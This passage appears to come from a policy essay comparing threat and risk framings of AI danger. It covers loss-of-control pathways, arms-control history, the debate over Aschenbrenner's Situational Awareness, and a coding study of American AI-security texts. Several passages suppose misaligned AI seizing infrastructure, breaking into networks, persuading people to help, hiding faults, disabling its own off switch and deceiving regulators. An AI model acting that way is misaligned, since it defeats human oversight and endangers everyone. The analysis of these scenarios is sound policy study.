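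Barnett and Scher's proposal combines the two frames. They think extinction is a likely result of the current course and want governments to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI projects worldwide. Using it could lead to a moratorium lasting decades, which is an extraordinary measure. But governments would have to build it in advance and keep monitoring the computers that AI developers use, which is closer to lasting precaution. Most of the work therefore fits the risk frame, although the urgency comes from the threat frame. Barnett and Scher concede that somebody could abuse such powers for authoritarian ends, but they hope careful design and enforcement by several countries would limit the danger.

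### Sudden and gradual loss of control

So far we have assumed that one system slips out of control. Kasirzadeh calls this the decisive pathway to existential catastrophe and contrasts it with an accumulative one, in which smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

The decisive pathway requires that the effects of a superintelligent system's actions spread rapidly through society, that the system can reach all critical infrastructure, and that each success makes the next one easier while human checks become less effective.

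Kasirzadeh illustrates the accumulative pathway with an imagined world in 2035. Convincing fakes make it almost impossible to tell what is real, criminals break into household devices, governments watch their citizens with AI, and automated trading makes markets unstable. People stop trusting institutions. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts power on three continents. Markets crash, the loss of trust makes it hard to restore order, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Earlier societies might have survived any one of these problems, but in this scenario each makes the others worse.

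Chin draws a similar distinction and describes each type of loss along several dimensions, including "intent" (whether somebody means to cause the harm) and "entity" (whether people or AI systems cause it).

| | Sudden loss of control | Gradual loss of control |
|---|---|---|
| Pathway (Kasirzadeh) | Decisive: one abrupt event | Accumulative: many disruptions, then collapse |
| Intent (Chin) | Variable: the system need only be competent enough to carry out a disastrous plan | Unintentional |
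| Entity (Chin) | AI | Variable: people, AI systems or both |
| Number of agents (Chin) | One | Many |
| Form of causation (Chin) | Linear | Non-linear, with effects that feed back on each other |
| Where to intervene (Chin) | Mainly during development | Mainly in how society adopts AI |
| Suitable governance (Kasirzadeh) | Central and strict, with rapid-response plans | Local and adaptable, like environmental agencies |

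Sudden loss is the better match for the threat frame because it involves one agent and a short path from action to harm. Even so, people would have created some of the conditions for it. A system can seize only the infrastructure it can reach, so Kasirzadeh suggests limiting what a superintelligent system connects to. But a very capable system might make its own connections by breaking into networks or persuading someone to help, so these limits would probably work best on less capable systems.

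Gradual loss of control fits the risk frame better, as Chin's historical example shows. On 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered in less than half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion. One large sell order had set off further selling by high-speed trading algorithms. There was no enemy to fight, and no single algorithm explains the crash. The word "gradual" can mislead, though, because the crash took only minutes once traders had spent years automating the market.

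The accumulative pathway supports the risk frame more strongly for AI as a whole than for misaligned AI in particular. Much of the harm in Kasirzadeh's scenario comes from people, such as criminals who break into devices and governments that spy on their citizens. Their AI systems may be doing exactly what they want. In Chin's example of gradual loss, AI displaces workers, who can no longer afford what they need and lose their autonomy. This could happen even if every system followed its owner's instructions perfectly.

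Kasirzadeh also answers two objections to the accumulative hypothesis. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, as the spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. That makes a global collapse more plausible, though it does not show that people could never recover from one. The second objection is that nobody could track so many small disruptions. Kasirzadeh regards this complexity as an advantage because it encourages people to study how different harms interact. This reply is less convincing, because regulators who cannot tell which harms are adding up to a catastrophe don't know what to regulate. Kasirzadeh accepts that the hypothesis needs testing with computer simulations.

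### What risk would be tolerable

A small probability can be misleading when the harm is permanent. Suppose, with an invented figure, that there is a 1 per cent chance each year of an irreversible loss of control. The chance of getting through one year safely is 0.99. The chance of getting through 20 years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 0.82. The chance of losing control at some point in those 20 years is therefore:

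1 − 0.99^20 ≈ 0.18, or about 18 per cent.

Over 50 years it would be almost 40 per cent. To keep the 20-year figure to 1 per cent, people would have to reduce the yearly chance to about one in 2,000.

A town with a 1 per cent yearly chance of a serious flood faces the same 18 per cent chance of at least one over 20 years. But its residents can rebuild, claim on their insurance and raise the wall where the water came in. They may reasonably decide that living by the sea is worth the risk. People could not recover from an irreversible loss of control over AI, or use what they learned from it to prevent another.

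The calculation also assumes that the yearly chance is known and constant, and neither is true of AI. If the chance were instead either zero or 2 per cent a year, and both seemed equally likely at the start, the 20-year figure would fall slightly, to about 17 per cent. Twenty years without a catastrophe would then be only weak evidence against the higher chance, lowering its probability from 50 to 40 per cent.

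In safety engineering, a tolerable risk is one that people accept for some benefit while they keep trying to reduce it. The idea works for railways, where accidents are frequent enough to count and passengers choose to travel. It is much harder to apply to human extinction, because nobody can reliably estimate its probability and most of the people who would die had no say in building the system. Chin oddly classifies the consequences of sudden loss of control as "internalized", or mostly confined to those directly involved, although the accompanying scenario ends in human extinction.

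One way to set a tolerable level of risk would be to multiply each outcome's value by its probability and choose the policy with the best total. *Democratising Risk*, a critique of the dominant approach to existential risk, lists this use of expected value under uncertainty among that approach's weaknesses. When extinction is one of the possible outcomes, a small change in a guessed probability can reverse the result, and nobody can check the guess.

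Weighing an 18 per cent chance of catastrophe against faster economic growth would also return the issue to normal politics. A regulator who wanted to keep a safety margin could decide which kinds of failure to tolerate, instead of looking for an acceptable probability of extinction. A company might be free to run agents that could delete the company's files, but not agents that control a whole power grid or can disable their own off switch. Such a rule doesn't require a precise probability, but someone must still judge correctly which failures people could recover from, and a deceptive system could mislead them.

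### When racing is one of the conditions

Barnett and Scher list racing between states and companies among the factors that make the core dangers worse, rather than as a core danger itself. They say developers who race are less able to be cautious, do the necessary safety research or notice signs of trouble. In Corry's terms, racing is a constitutive cause of harm. In the grid example, this makes the foreign competitor part of the problem, along with the company that chose to shorten its tests.

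This gives a government a reason to care about a rival's AI programme without treating the rival as the enemy. Suppose, again with invented figures, that two countries each run a project with a 1 per cent yearly chance of causing an irreversible loss of control. Such a loss would affect everyone, so everyone faces a combined yearly risk of about 2 per cent. If one country stopped the other's project, the risk would fall to 1 per cent. But if the effort to get ahead raised the risk from its own project to 2 per cent, the world would be no safer. An agreement that made both projects safer could lower the risk more than either of these outcomes.

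An official can easily slide from this reasoning back into a threat frame through steps that may each sound sensible: the rival's laboratories are careless, careless laboratories could cause a catastrophe, so our country has to win. The official has left out the home country's own speed, which is the kind of omission Wæver warned about.

Barnett and Scher compare several ways in which governments might respond. They rate the danger of losing control as high if the United States runs a national project to build advanced AI before its rivals do, and as low if countries agree to halt. They rate it as medium if states threaten to sabotage each other's projects, but rate the danger of war in that case as high. Both openly favour a halt, but their rating for sabotage is still a reason not to assume that hostility between states always makes AI more dangerous, since it might slow the technology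 down while making war more likely.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give a less drastic example. The American government could require AI companies to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, to stop China from copying them. This could also keep dangerous systems away from terrorists, so a government that acts only for its own nation may end up protecting others. But they also warn that national securitization can make international agreements harder to reach. The outcome depends heavily on which danger a government puts first.

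How officials classify the problem also affects who handles it. Chin treats the race between countries as a "geopolitical risk" whose harm is war, and the matching remedies concern diplomacy more than AI development. A government organised this way might assign the race to its foreign ministry and loss of control to its engineers, leaving no one responsible for checking whether the race was shortening the testing of AI systems.

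States may also compete over how to describe the danger. An opinion piece in the Inquirer suggests that governments sign declarations about shared AI risks and then return to fierce competition because defining AI risk has itself become a new area of rivalry. If so, a government could propose rules in the language of shared risk but choose the ones that would slow its rival most.

### When attention moves from the AI to society

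People who use the risk frame can also stop focusing on the AI, even if they don't focus on a rival instead. Corry describes riskification as strengthening whatever people want to protect, and with AI this can become a programme for improving society in general.

Sornette and colleagues recommend moving the focus of AI safety from moral alignment to what they call structural governance. Their proposals include liability and competition rules, independent audits, limits on the speed of deployment, and barriers that stop a failure in one sector from spreading to others. Many of these would help against a misaligned system. A mandatory delay before the grid agent took over might have given someone time to notice the hidden faults. They also rightly stress that a technically aligned system can do harm in a market that rewards exploitation. But a regulator who made that the main concern could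 spend the whole budget on market power and never find out what the agent was hiding.

Chin explains why this shift is tempting when control is lost gradually. General-purpose AI is useful, so few people want to stop it at the source, and much of the remaining work is helping society adapt. Chin still thinks developers' work on the systems themselves is necessary, though not sufficient. The Federation of American Scientists also recommends resilience but adds that it should not excuse preventable risks upstream.

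Its example of polio shows when resilience is most effective. Vaccination made people less vulnerable to the virus and also weakened the threat itself, because the virus had fewer people to spread through. Paper records and backup generators could keep a hospital open during a bounded loss of control, but they would not weaken a misaligned AI, and someone would still have to regain control of it.

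## What past threats to humanity show about rivalry between states

A country can make its hospitals and power stations more resilient on its own, but limiting dangerous AI development everywhere would require rival governments to agree. Rival governments have tried to agree on limits on dangerous technology before, beginning with the atomic bomb.

### Rival states and the atomic bomb

In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would take charge of dangerous work on atomic energy in every country. The Americans would give up their bombs once the system of control was working. The Soviet Union, which had no bomb yet, wanted them to disarm first. Neither side gave way, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

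Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, studied the years 1944 to 1951 for lessons about later technologies. They found that radical schemes for international control can win broad support, though the support may be fragile and partly cynical. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), an article on the history of the atomic bomb, reaches a similar view. According to its author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, leading scientists and many politicians wanted international control or even a world government, but President Truman was only half persuaded and Stalin seems never to have considered it.

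Nathan Sears, who had proposed "existential security" as a policy in 2020, tried to explain such outcomes in his doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure* (2023). Its abstract appears on a memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*. Sears argued that macrosecuritization and national securitization give governments competing accounts of a danger, the first calling for joint restraint and the second for each state to build up its own power. The great powers may agree on extraordinary measures if macrosecuritization prevails, but if national securitization does, in Sears's words, "fear of 'the Other' outweighs fear of an existential threat".

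He gave the great powers the central role because no world government can speak or act for humanity. In an earlier paper, he redefined a great power as a state able to destroy humanity. He compared eight leading states on nuclear war, climate change and AI, and concluded that only the United States, Russia and China qualified. The states most able to cause the catastrophe are therefore the ones that would have to agree on how to protect humanity from it.

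Sears thought three conditions decide which account prevails: how stable the distribution of power between states is, how much influence the advocates of each account have at home, and what political leaders believe about the threat. All three were unfavourable in 1946. The United States had the bomb and the Soviet Union was trying to get it, the American scientists who favoured international control were losing influence to the security establishment, and neither country's leader was fully convinced that the bomb endangered everyone.

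Buzan and Wæver suggest another reason why appeals to the nation tend to win out over appeals to humanity. Nations define themselves partly against other nations, and each round of rivalry strengthens people's sense of belonging to a "we". Humanity has no such rival, so people feel less loyal to it. A minister who warns of climate change therefore has to create feelings that already exist when the threat is a foreign army.

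AI could be an exception, because a misaligned system that resists correction might serve as the "other" that humanity has lacked. This could make macrosecuritization easier than it was for nuclear weapons or climate change. However, people would have to see the system as an opponent before it became too powerful to stop, and they can more easily picture a foreign government as one.

### How to tell success from failure

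Sears's theory depends on how he classified his cases. The dissertation examines three in detail: international control of atomic energy from 1942 to 1946, the Biological Weapons Convention from 1968 to 1972, and AI since 2014. Gideon Futerman, a writer on existential risk who applied the theory to AI in 2024, describes a wider set of ten cases. *Nathan Sears* (Belfield 2023), a tribute by a University of Cambridge researcher, gives a similar list and divides the dangers by whether the great powers agreed to act on them.

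The table combines the two accounts and treats the dissertation's two climate cases as one. The last column is not from Sears's work. It is a rough judgement of how much the great powers would have had to give up under an agreement.

| Danger or proposal | Outcome, according to Sears | What the great powers would have had to give up |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Full or partial success | Weapons that armies found hard to aim |
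| Spread of nuclear weapons | Full or partial success | Very little, since they kept their own |
| Hole in the ozone layer | Full or partial success | Certain industrial chemicals |
| Nuclear winter (smoke from burning cities blocking out the sun) | Full or partial success | Some warheads, but not the ability to deter |
| International control of atomic energy | Failure | The bomb, or the chance to build one |
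| Ban on nuclear weapons | Failure | Their whole arsenals |
| Climate change | Failure | The fuels on which their economies ran |
| Loss of biodiversity | Failure | Much of the way they farm and use land |
| AI | Failure so far | A technology with great military and commercial value |

The great powers agreed when they had little to lose by it. This suggests a simpler explanation than Sears's, in which governments weigh what they would lose and then choose the language that suits their decision. A government would talk about the nation while it wanted to keep a weapon, and could talk about humanity once it had no further use for it. Someone who already knew the outcomes estimated the losses in the table, so the estimates can't establish this explanation either. But they show why researchers would need cases in which the potential losses were similar and the narratives differed.

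Sears's theory allows for material interests, since the distribution of power is one of his three conditions, but it is hard to tell how much the narrative adds to the explanation. The Soviet Union had a strong reason to reject the Baruch Plan however anyone described the bomb, because the plan would have required it to stop its own programme while the Americans still had theirs.

A second problem is the definition of failure. According to Sears, macrosecuritization fails when someone with a legitimate voice frames an issue as a threat to humanity's survival and offers a way out, but "fails to catalyze a response by states that is sufficient" to make humanity secure. Futerman infers that if national securitization leads to this kind of failure, it is dangerous by definition. The inference is valid, but only the danger follows from the definition. The claim that national securitization caused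 the inadequate response still needs evidence. A researcher who knows that a negotiation failed could easily assume that the national narrative must have prevailed. To avoid this, the researcher would have to classify the speeches without knowing how the negotiations ended.

"Sufficient" is also hard to judge. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded, whereas Sears credited the efforts against proliferation and nuclear winter with some success. The stricter verdict is defensible because thousands of nuclear weapons still exist, but the fact that many more countries could have acquired them supports the more generous one. There are only about ten cases, so reclassifying two or three would change the pattern considerably.

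### When national interest protects everyone

Of the successes Sears describes, the Biological Weapons Convention is the most important, because it came about during the Cold War. It bans developing, producing or acquiring an entire class of weapons. According to *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*, it took effect on 26 March 1975, and Kiribati became its 189th member in May 2025. These facts are consistent with rivals putting humanity first.

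The American decision that preceded the treaty looks more self-interested. President Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the negotiations were complete and without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. He seems to have doubted that anyone could aim such weapons reliably, since a Hoover Institution publication on biosecurity warns that genetic targeting could undermine one of the three reasons he gave. The United States also had a large nuclear arsenal and little to gain by showing poorer countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction.

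The biological case therefore supports a different argument, that national security motives can serve everyone. A country that renounces a weapon for its own reasons also makes its neighbours safer, even if its officials feel no loyalty to humanity as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells allow for this possibility in their example of rules that protect model weights.

Belfield doubts that the convention should count as a success, because the Soviet Union cheated and ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. The convention had no inspectors who could have uncovered the programme. American self-interest was enough to end the American programme, but neither that nor an agreement in the name of humanity could end the Soviet one.

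Belfield proposes the control of anti-ballistic missiles as a better example of agreement between great powers. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their defences against each other's nuclear missiles. Each feared that an effective defence would tempt the other to strike first, or at least push both into building more missiles to get through it. The two governments remained rivals and were still protecting their own nations, but they accepted a limit because they had come to see unrestricted competition as part of the danger. The agreement lasted until 2002, when the United States withdrew.

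These cases suggest that the choice between nation and humanity matters less than Sears's theory implies. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) says that national and existential security are often intertwined, since a catastrophe that destroys civilisation also destroys its nations. It traces the nuclear powers' unwillingness to disarm partly to ontological security, meaning a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A government that regards its nuclear arsenal as part of its identity may refuse to give it up even when disarming would make its people safer.

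What a government names as the threat may matter more than whom it wants to protect. Suppose two defence ministers care only about their own country. The first thinks the danger is a foreign AI project and asks for a larger one at home. The second thinks the danger is any AI system that people cannot control, including one built at home, and asks for limits on all such systems. Both ministers practise national securitization, but only the second has a reason to slow down the country's own laboratories and to want a rival to do the same.

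Like a biological weapon, a misaligned AI could harm the country that made it as much as anyone else. If leaders believed this, national interest might be enough to stop them building one. But armies had little use for biological weapons, while companies and governments can profit from an AI system until it escapes control, so leaders would have to give up something valuable because of a danger they had not yet seen.

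### Why dangerous technologies remain

Rivalry may explain why states built the bomb, but they still have it partly because they came to depend on it. *Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* starts from the Collingridge dilemma. When a technology is new, people can easily give it up but don't agree on whether it is dangerous. By the time they agree, armies and industries depend on it and it is hard to give up. In 1946, people disagreed about whether the bomb threatened everyone or required extraordinary measures. By the time the danger was widely accepted, states had built their defences around the bomb.

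The article also describes a "tragedy of the uncommons", in which people neglect rare disasters even when the damage could be enormous. Many people believe that nuclear weapons prevent major wars but would cause much greater destruction if deterrence failed. Relying on them may appeal to a government that will leave office in a few years, because it gets most of the benefit while later generations and other countries bear most of the expected harm. Each later government faces the same choice until deterrence fails.

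Surveys from the Cold War and more recent years support part of this explanation. Many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and colleagues concluded in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future, and unemployment and inflation as immediate problems. People also felt they could do nothing about nuclear war. Uchaev and Kvartalnov likewise link failed macrosecuritization to how people think about time. They regard earlier explanations as ad hoc, and note that anyone who warns of an existential threat also makes a claim about how long humanity may have left.

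The article on lock-in extends the argument to AI more cautiously. Philosophers distinguish a state risk, which grows the longer people remain exposed to it, from a transition risk, which they face once. Nuclear war is a state risk. Superintelligent AI is often treated as a transition risk, on the assumption that people will be safe once they have aligned it. The article casts doubt on this assumption, because aligning AI may be a long and messy process, and a solution that works for one generation of systems may fail for the next.

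In that case, AI companies could face the same temptation as governments with nuclear weapons. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect advanced AI to cause extinction, compare the companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung brings five times as much money, except the top one, where whoever reaches it kills everyone. Nobody knows which rung is the top. One more step may always look worthwhile to a climber who cares little about the future. Competition makes this worse, but a company with no rivals might keep climbing too.

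### Where riskification fits

Sears divided narratives by whom they protect, so he compared two forms of securitization. He did not test whether riskification would have worked better than either.

Macrosecuritization has few successes, and some of them might belong to riskification instead. One is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments agreed to reduce the chemicals that damage the ozone layer. They have since tightened the limits several times, with regular advice from scientific and technical panels. This is close to a risk frame by Corry's criteria, because governments acted on the conditions that made the harm possible and built lasting institutions to do it.

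The nuclear cases support the opposite conclusion. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on hotlines, inspections and limits on missiles, which made accidental war less likely and let both keep their arsenals. These measures provided lasting governance of the danger, but they may also have helped make it permanent, since people find it easier to live with a weapon that seems well managed. Regulators who made each generation of AI somewhat safer could likewise make it easier for companies to justify building the next.

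The ten cases were selected for another purpose and cannot provide a fair test of the two frames. A fair test would compare dangers of similar size and similar cost to prevent, some described as threats and others as risks. It would also include dangers that governments treated as risks and then failed to control.

### The dispute over *Situational Awareness*

In his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner made the best-known case for treating advanced AI as a matter of national security. Futerman replied that the essay repeats the narrative Sears had associated with failure.

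Aschenbrenner expects AI systems to be able to do the work of AI researchers within a few years. They could then improve AI much faster than people can and quickly produce superintelligence, a system far more capable than any human. He thinks this would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps even over countries with nuclear weapons. He fears that American laboratories are poorly protected and that China could steal their work just before the decisive step. He thinks the American government will have to take charge of development in what he calls "the Project".

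He acknowledges the danger of losing control. One of the three principles of what he calls "AGI realism" is "We must not screw it up", and safety is one of his main reasons for wanting an American lead. Developers with a two-year lead can stop for six months to solve a safety problem, but those with a two-month lead may feel unable to stop at all. He doubts that a treaty would be stable, since a country that cheated might need only a short time to reach superintelligence and overpower the others. He would rather wait to negotiate with China until it is clear that the United States will win.

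Futerman begins with the essay's language, counting 31 mentions of "national security" and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", he finds one that clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity and three that refer to an "existential race" with China. The essay's three principles are more revealing than these counts. The first two are that superintelligence is a matter of national security and that "America must lead", so by the essay's standard, success depends largely on the position of one country.

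Futerman's stronger objection is that a lead may not provide the time Aschenbrenner expects. Once officials believe that national survival depends on AI, they are unlikely to say they are far enough ahead to slow down. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, continued after the German bomb project had failed. American officials later worried about a "missile gap" with the Soviet Union that did not exist. In both cases, people in the security establishment believed they were in a race when they were not. To use its lead for safety, a government would have to reverse the sense of emergency that had produced the lead.

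He also thinks the essay could help bring about the race it predicts. If superintelligence is so expensive that only a huge government project can build it, then persuading the government to start one brings the danger closer. Without the project, states could pause by not spending the money. This argument fails if private companies can pay for the work.

A defender of Aschenbrenner could reply that incentives matter more than rhetoric. If superintelligence would decide wars and create enormous wealth, governments would pursue it however essayists described it. In the comments on Futerman's critique, one reader who agreed with many of Aschenbrenner's forecasts still thought his essay seemed designed to make its story come true. Another answered that the essay's main claims were empirical, so critics who thought them wrong should explain why.

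That is a reasonable demand, because a forecast can be correct even if publishing it is dangerous. Still, the missile gap shows that governments act on their beliefs about a rival, which may be wrong. Narratives probably have the most influence when the facts are uncertain, for example when nobody knows how far a foreign laboratory has got or whether its owners want to race. An essay might change whether officials assume the worst about China, though it is unlikely to change the military value of superintelligence.

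Futerman prefers macrosecuritization, possibly leading to a moratorium. He notes that much existing work on AI safety, such as technical standards and tests of dangerous abilities, belongs to normal politics or riskification and does not need an emergency. He expects national securitization to displace this work unless officials see the AI itself as the threat.

Aschenbrenner and Futerman also draw different conclusions from the military stakes. Futerman argues that if other nuclear powers believed an American project would soon make their weapons useless, they might attack it while they still could. He thinks the fear of such a war could lead states to cooperate, and that agreement should be easier than in 1946, when only one side had the bomb. He points out that negotiators drew up and discussed the Baruch Plan in only about a year, but they never reached an agreement, so the plan is a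 poor precedent for speed.

Any agreement would also have to prevent the kind of cheating seen with biological weapons, when one party signed the treaty and secretly expanded its programme. Futerman expects a superintelligence project to need so much money and infrastructure that a rival could probably detect it. If developers learned to build such a system with far less computing power, inspectors might find the project too late, and Aschenbrenner's doubts about treaties would be well founded.

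## What studies of official and expert texts find

Futerman's word counts come from a single essay. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied similar questions in 25 American texts. They examined whether officials, experts and journalists who treat AI as a security matter describe a threat or a risk, and whether they want to protect the nation or humanity.

### Choosing and coding the texts

The texts come from the American government, technical and scientific organisations and experts, and the press. Each had to come through a recognised channel, from someone with the authority or expertise to influence public debate. For the government texts, the researchers searched federal departments' websites for documents that explicitly discussed AI together with national security, technological risks or emerging threats. They kept documents with mixed or contradictory views so that the selection would not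 simply confirm one hypothesis.

They then labelled passages with codes such as "threat", "regulation" or "adversary". They took their first codes from securitization theory and added more after an initial round of reading, for a total of 30. They counted how often each code appeared and how often two codes appeared together, then went back to the passages to interpret the counts.

For the threat frame, they looked for explicit language about threats and security, and for urgent calls to act. For the risk frame, they looked for references to the underlying causes of harm, everyday and pervasive dangers, ways of measuring risk, and familiar kinds of regulation.

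The most common reported code was "security", with 1,367 uses, followed by "risk" with 1,135, "threat" with 383 and "adversary" with 255. The word "risk" alone is an unreliable sign that Americans mostly discuss AI as a risk, and the words used around it are better evidence.

### Which words appear together

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells published how often seven codes for danger appeared alongside seven other codes. The table gives four of their rows and combines the counts for "danger", "harm" and "terrorism" in one column. The totals cover only the pairings they listed.

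| | Risk | Threat | Catastrophic | Adversary | Danger, harm or terrorism | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Militarization | 27 | 11 | 0 | 18 | 7 | 63 |
| Regulation | 66 | 7 | 19 | 1 | 20 | 113 |
| Control | 106 | 14 | 41 | 13 | 25 | 199 |
| Security | 145 | 90 | 29 | 25 | 41 | 330 |

"Adversary" makes up 18 of the 63 pairings with "militarization", or 29 per cent, but only one of the 113 with "regulation". Across all seven rows, it accounts for 71 of 920 pairings. If those 71 were spread in proportion to row size, about five would fall under "militarization" and nine under "regulation". Passages about enemies were therefore much more likely to discuss armed forces than rules for AI.

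"Catastrophic" has the opposite pattern, appearing 19 times with "regulation" and 41 times with "control" but never with "militarization". People who wrote about catastrophe seem not to have been thinking about military competition, at least in the same passage.

The counts cannot show that talk of rivals drives out talk of catastrophe, because they combine texts by different authors. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells found that groups of scientists often used "catastrophic" while domestic government documents did not use it in the same way. Scientists may simply write about catastrophes and defence officials about enemies, without anyone having shifted attention from one to the other. To detect such a shift, a researcher would have to follow the same authors over time or compare the opening of a document with its recommendations.

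The researchers used the "militarization" code 575 times, and at most about one in nine of those uses came with any of the seven danger codes. The code that most often appeared with it was "risk", ahead of "adversary", so military passages used risk language too.

### A commission and a president

The sharpest contrast in the study is between the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, a body that advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's October 2023 executive order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI.

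"Militarization" made up 10.67 per cent of the codings in the commission's report and 1.60 per cent of those in the order. For "regulation" the figures were 3.34 and 20.32 per cent. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also counted 696 references to China in the commission's report, which they see as constructing a hostile "other". The count is hard to interpret without the length of the report, and a country can be mentioned as a partner as well as an enemy. It is more convincing evidence for their interpretation when combined with the military language and the "adversary" code, which made up 5.5 per cent of the codings.

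They suggest that the difference reflects the two institutions' roles. A national security commission's job is to look for threats, while the White House has to run agencies that already manage risks through regulation. They also consider a political explanation, since most of the threat-based documents date from Donald Trump's first term and the risk-based ones were more common under Biden.

Comparing the two texts cannot distinguish between these explanations, because the texts come from different institutions under different presidents. They are also four years apart, with the release of ChatGPT in between, and they are different kinds of document. An executive order instructs agencies, so it was always likely to contain more about regulation than a commission's advice on national security.

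The collection also includes a 2020 report on AI and national security by the Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with background research. "Militarization" made up 43.7 per cent of the report's codings, about four times the commission's share, even though the service has no defence mission. The report's subject probably explains this better than the institution that wrote it.

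Trump's executive orders also differ from each other. His 2019 order has a section on protecting America's advantage in AI, while his 2020 order on the government's use of AI mostly treats dangers as indirect consequences to manage, as Biden's order does. This difference is some evidence against a purely political explanation, but Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells rightly call the matter inconclusive. A better test would compare what the same office wrote on the same subject under two presidents.

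### Placing the texts by frame and scale

Most of the technical and scientific texts were about protecting humanity. The best-known example is the 2023 statement by the Center for AI Safety, an American organisation, which calls for the risk of extinction from AI to be given the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between scientists, issued longer statements in Oxford, Beijing and Venice in 2023 and 2024. The table classifies these and the two government texts by frame and by who is to be protected, following Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, and adds the danger that each describes.

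| | Threat frame | Risk frame |
|---|---|---|
| **The nation must be protected** | Commission's interim report (2019): China as a rival in AI | Biden's executive order (2023): security risks from AI in areas such as biotechnology and critical infrastructure |
| **Humanity must be protected** | Extinction statement (2023): extinction from AI, with no cause given | International Dialogues statements (2023–2024): unsafe development, deployment or use of AI |

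The International Dialogues statements fit riskification most clearly. The scientists who met in Beijing warned of catastrophic or even existential risks within our lifetimes, which is as alarming as anything in the threat column. But they traced the danger to unsafe ways of building and using AI and proposed technical research and an international system of governance, as is typical of riskification.

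The extinction statement is harder to classify. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells put it in the threat column because it names an existential danger, conveys urgency and compares AI with nuclear war, which has historically justified exceptional measures. Yet it is one sentence long and proposes no measures. It uses the words "mitigating" and "risk", and it also compares AI with pandemics, which governments deal with partly through permanent health agencies. People who want an emergency halt to AI development could sign it, as could people who want a licensing office. It seems better to leave it between the two columns.

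Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells count the executive order as risk-based securitization because it gives AI more attention than apparently lesser risks and names national security as something to protect, though they also observe that one of its main requirements would fit within normal politics. Developers of models above a certain threshold had to report on their training and test results, much as makers of drugs and aircraft report to their regulators. They think a system in which governments registered, monitored and controlled every sufficiently capable AI would probably need securitization first.

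Two of the 25 texts do not fit in the table because the researchers judged that they followed the logic of normal politics. One is a 2024 State Department statement on AI and sustainable development, which mentions no enemy, no military response and nothing in need of protection.

Some expert texts, though written outside government, also focused on national rivalry rather than on humanity as a whole. Aschenbrenner's essay belongs with the commission's report, as does Project 2025, a policy programme that more than a hundred conservative groups contributed to. Project 2025 calls for an end to aiding the Chinese Communist Party's approach to AI.

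The commission's report is in the same cell as the invented speaker who wanted the army to stop an AI agent in the power grid, but the speaker was worried about an AI system and the commission mainly about China. So the combination of frame and scale does not show what someone is worried about.

The duties a text creates are more informative. Biden's order required developers to provide information about their models, so it directed officials' attention to AI systems. But a terrorist using a chatbot could cause many of the dangers the order listed as easily as an AI system with its own aims could. Attention to AI systems is therefore not the same as attention to misalignment.

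### How far the findings can be trusted

The 25 texts show that both frames exist in American debate, but not how common each is, because the researchers chose government documents that already discussed AI as a matter of security or risk. A search for documents about AI and farming would have found many that treat AI as a matter of normal politics.

The press is the weakest part of the sample. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells chose CNN and *The New York Times* to represent it, but their reference list has no article from either. The two pieces they cite as news articles come from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* and the Science Media Centre, which collects experts' reactions for journalists.

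They also report no check on whether a second person would have coded the passages the same way. This matters most for a code such as "control", which they used 659 times. The word can refer to keeping AI under human control, but also to export controls, arms control, controls on access to data and government control of companies, and the study does not separate these meanings.

The 41 passages that combine "control" and "catastrophic" might therefore be about losing control of AI, or about controls that governments should impose to prevent some other disaster. A sentence such as "Export controls will keep catastrophic weapons out of enemy hands" could also count, so anyone using the code to measure concern about loss of control might instead be measuring concern about China.

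The article's main recommendation goes beyond what the texts can support. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that managing risks leads to more sustainable and cooperative policies than identifying threats. They raise the familiar objections to emergency powers and also argue that focusing on threats directs money towards narrow strategic interests. They think risk management can address a wider range of social and economic concerns, and that rival governments can agree on it more easily because it doesn't keep everyone in a state of emergency.

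These arguments are reasonable, and the researchers acknowledge that risk language has costs, such as making insecurity seem permanent. But they did not track what followed any of the 25 texts. To measure the effect of each frame, they would have had to compare the policies, budgets or agreements that came after similar texts. Even then, the frame might not explain the differences, because governments that already wanted to cooperate might have chosen risk language for that reason.

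They also conclude that how a government describes the danger matters more than whom it wants to protect. This is easier to defend, and the history of arms control supports it. For example, a government that fears terrorists will use AI to design a biological weapon might make its developers limit what their models can do in biology, and make companies that sell synthetic DNA screen their orders more strictly. These measures would make other countries safer too.

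By contrast, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended in 2024 a programme like the Manhattan Project to speed up the development of artificial general intelligence. Both policies would serve the nation, but only the first would make AI systems themselves less dangerous.

### One vocabulary in three jurisdictions

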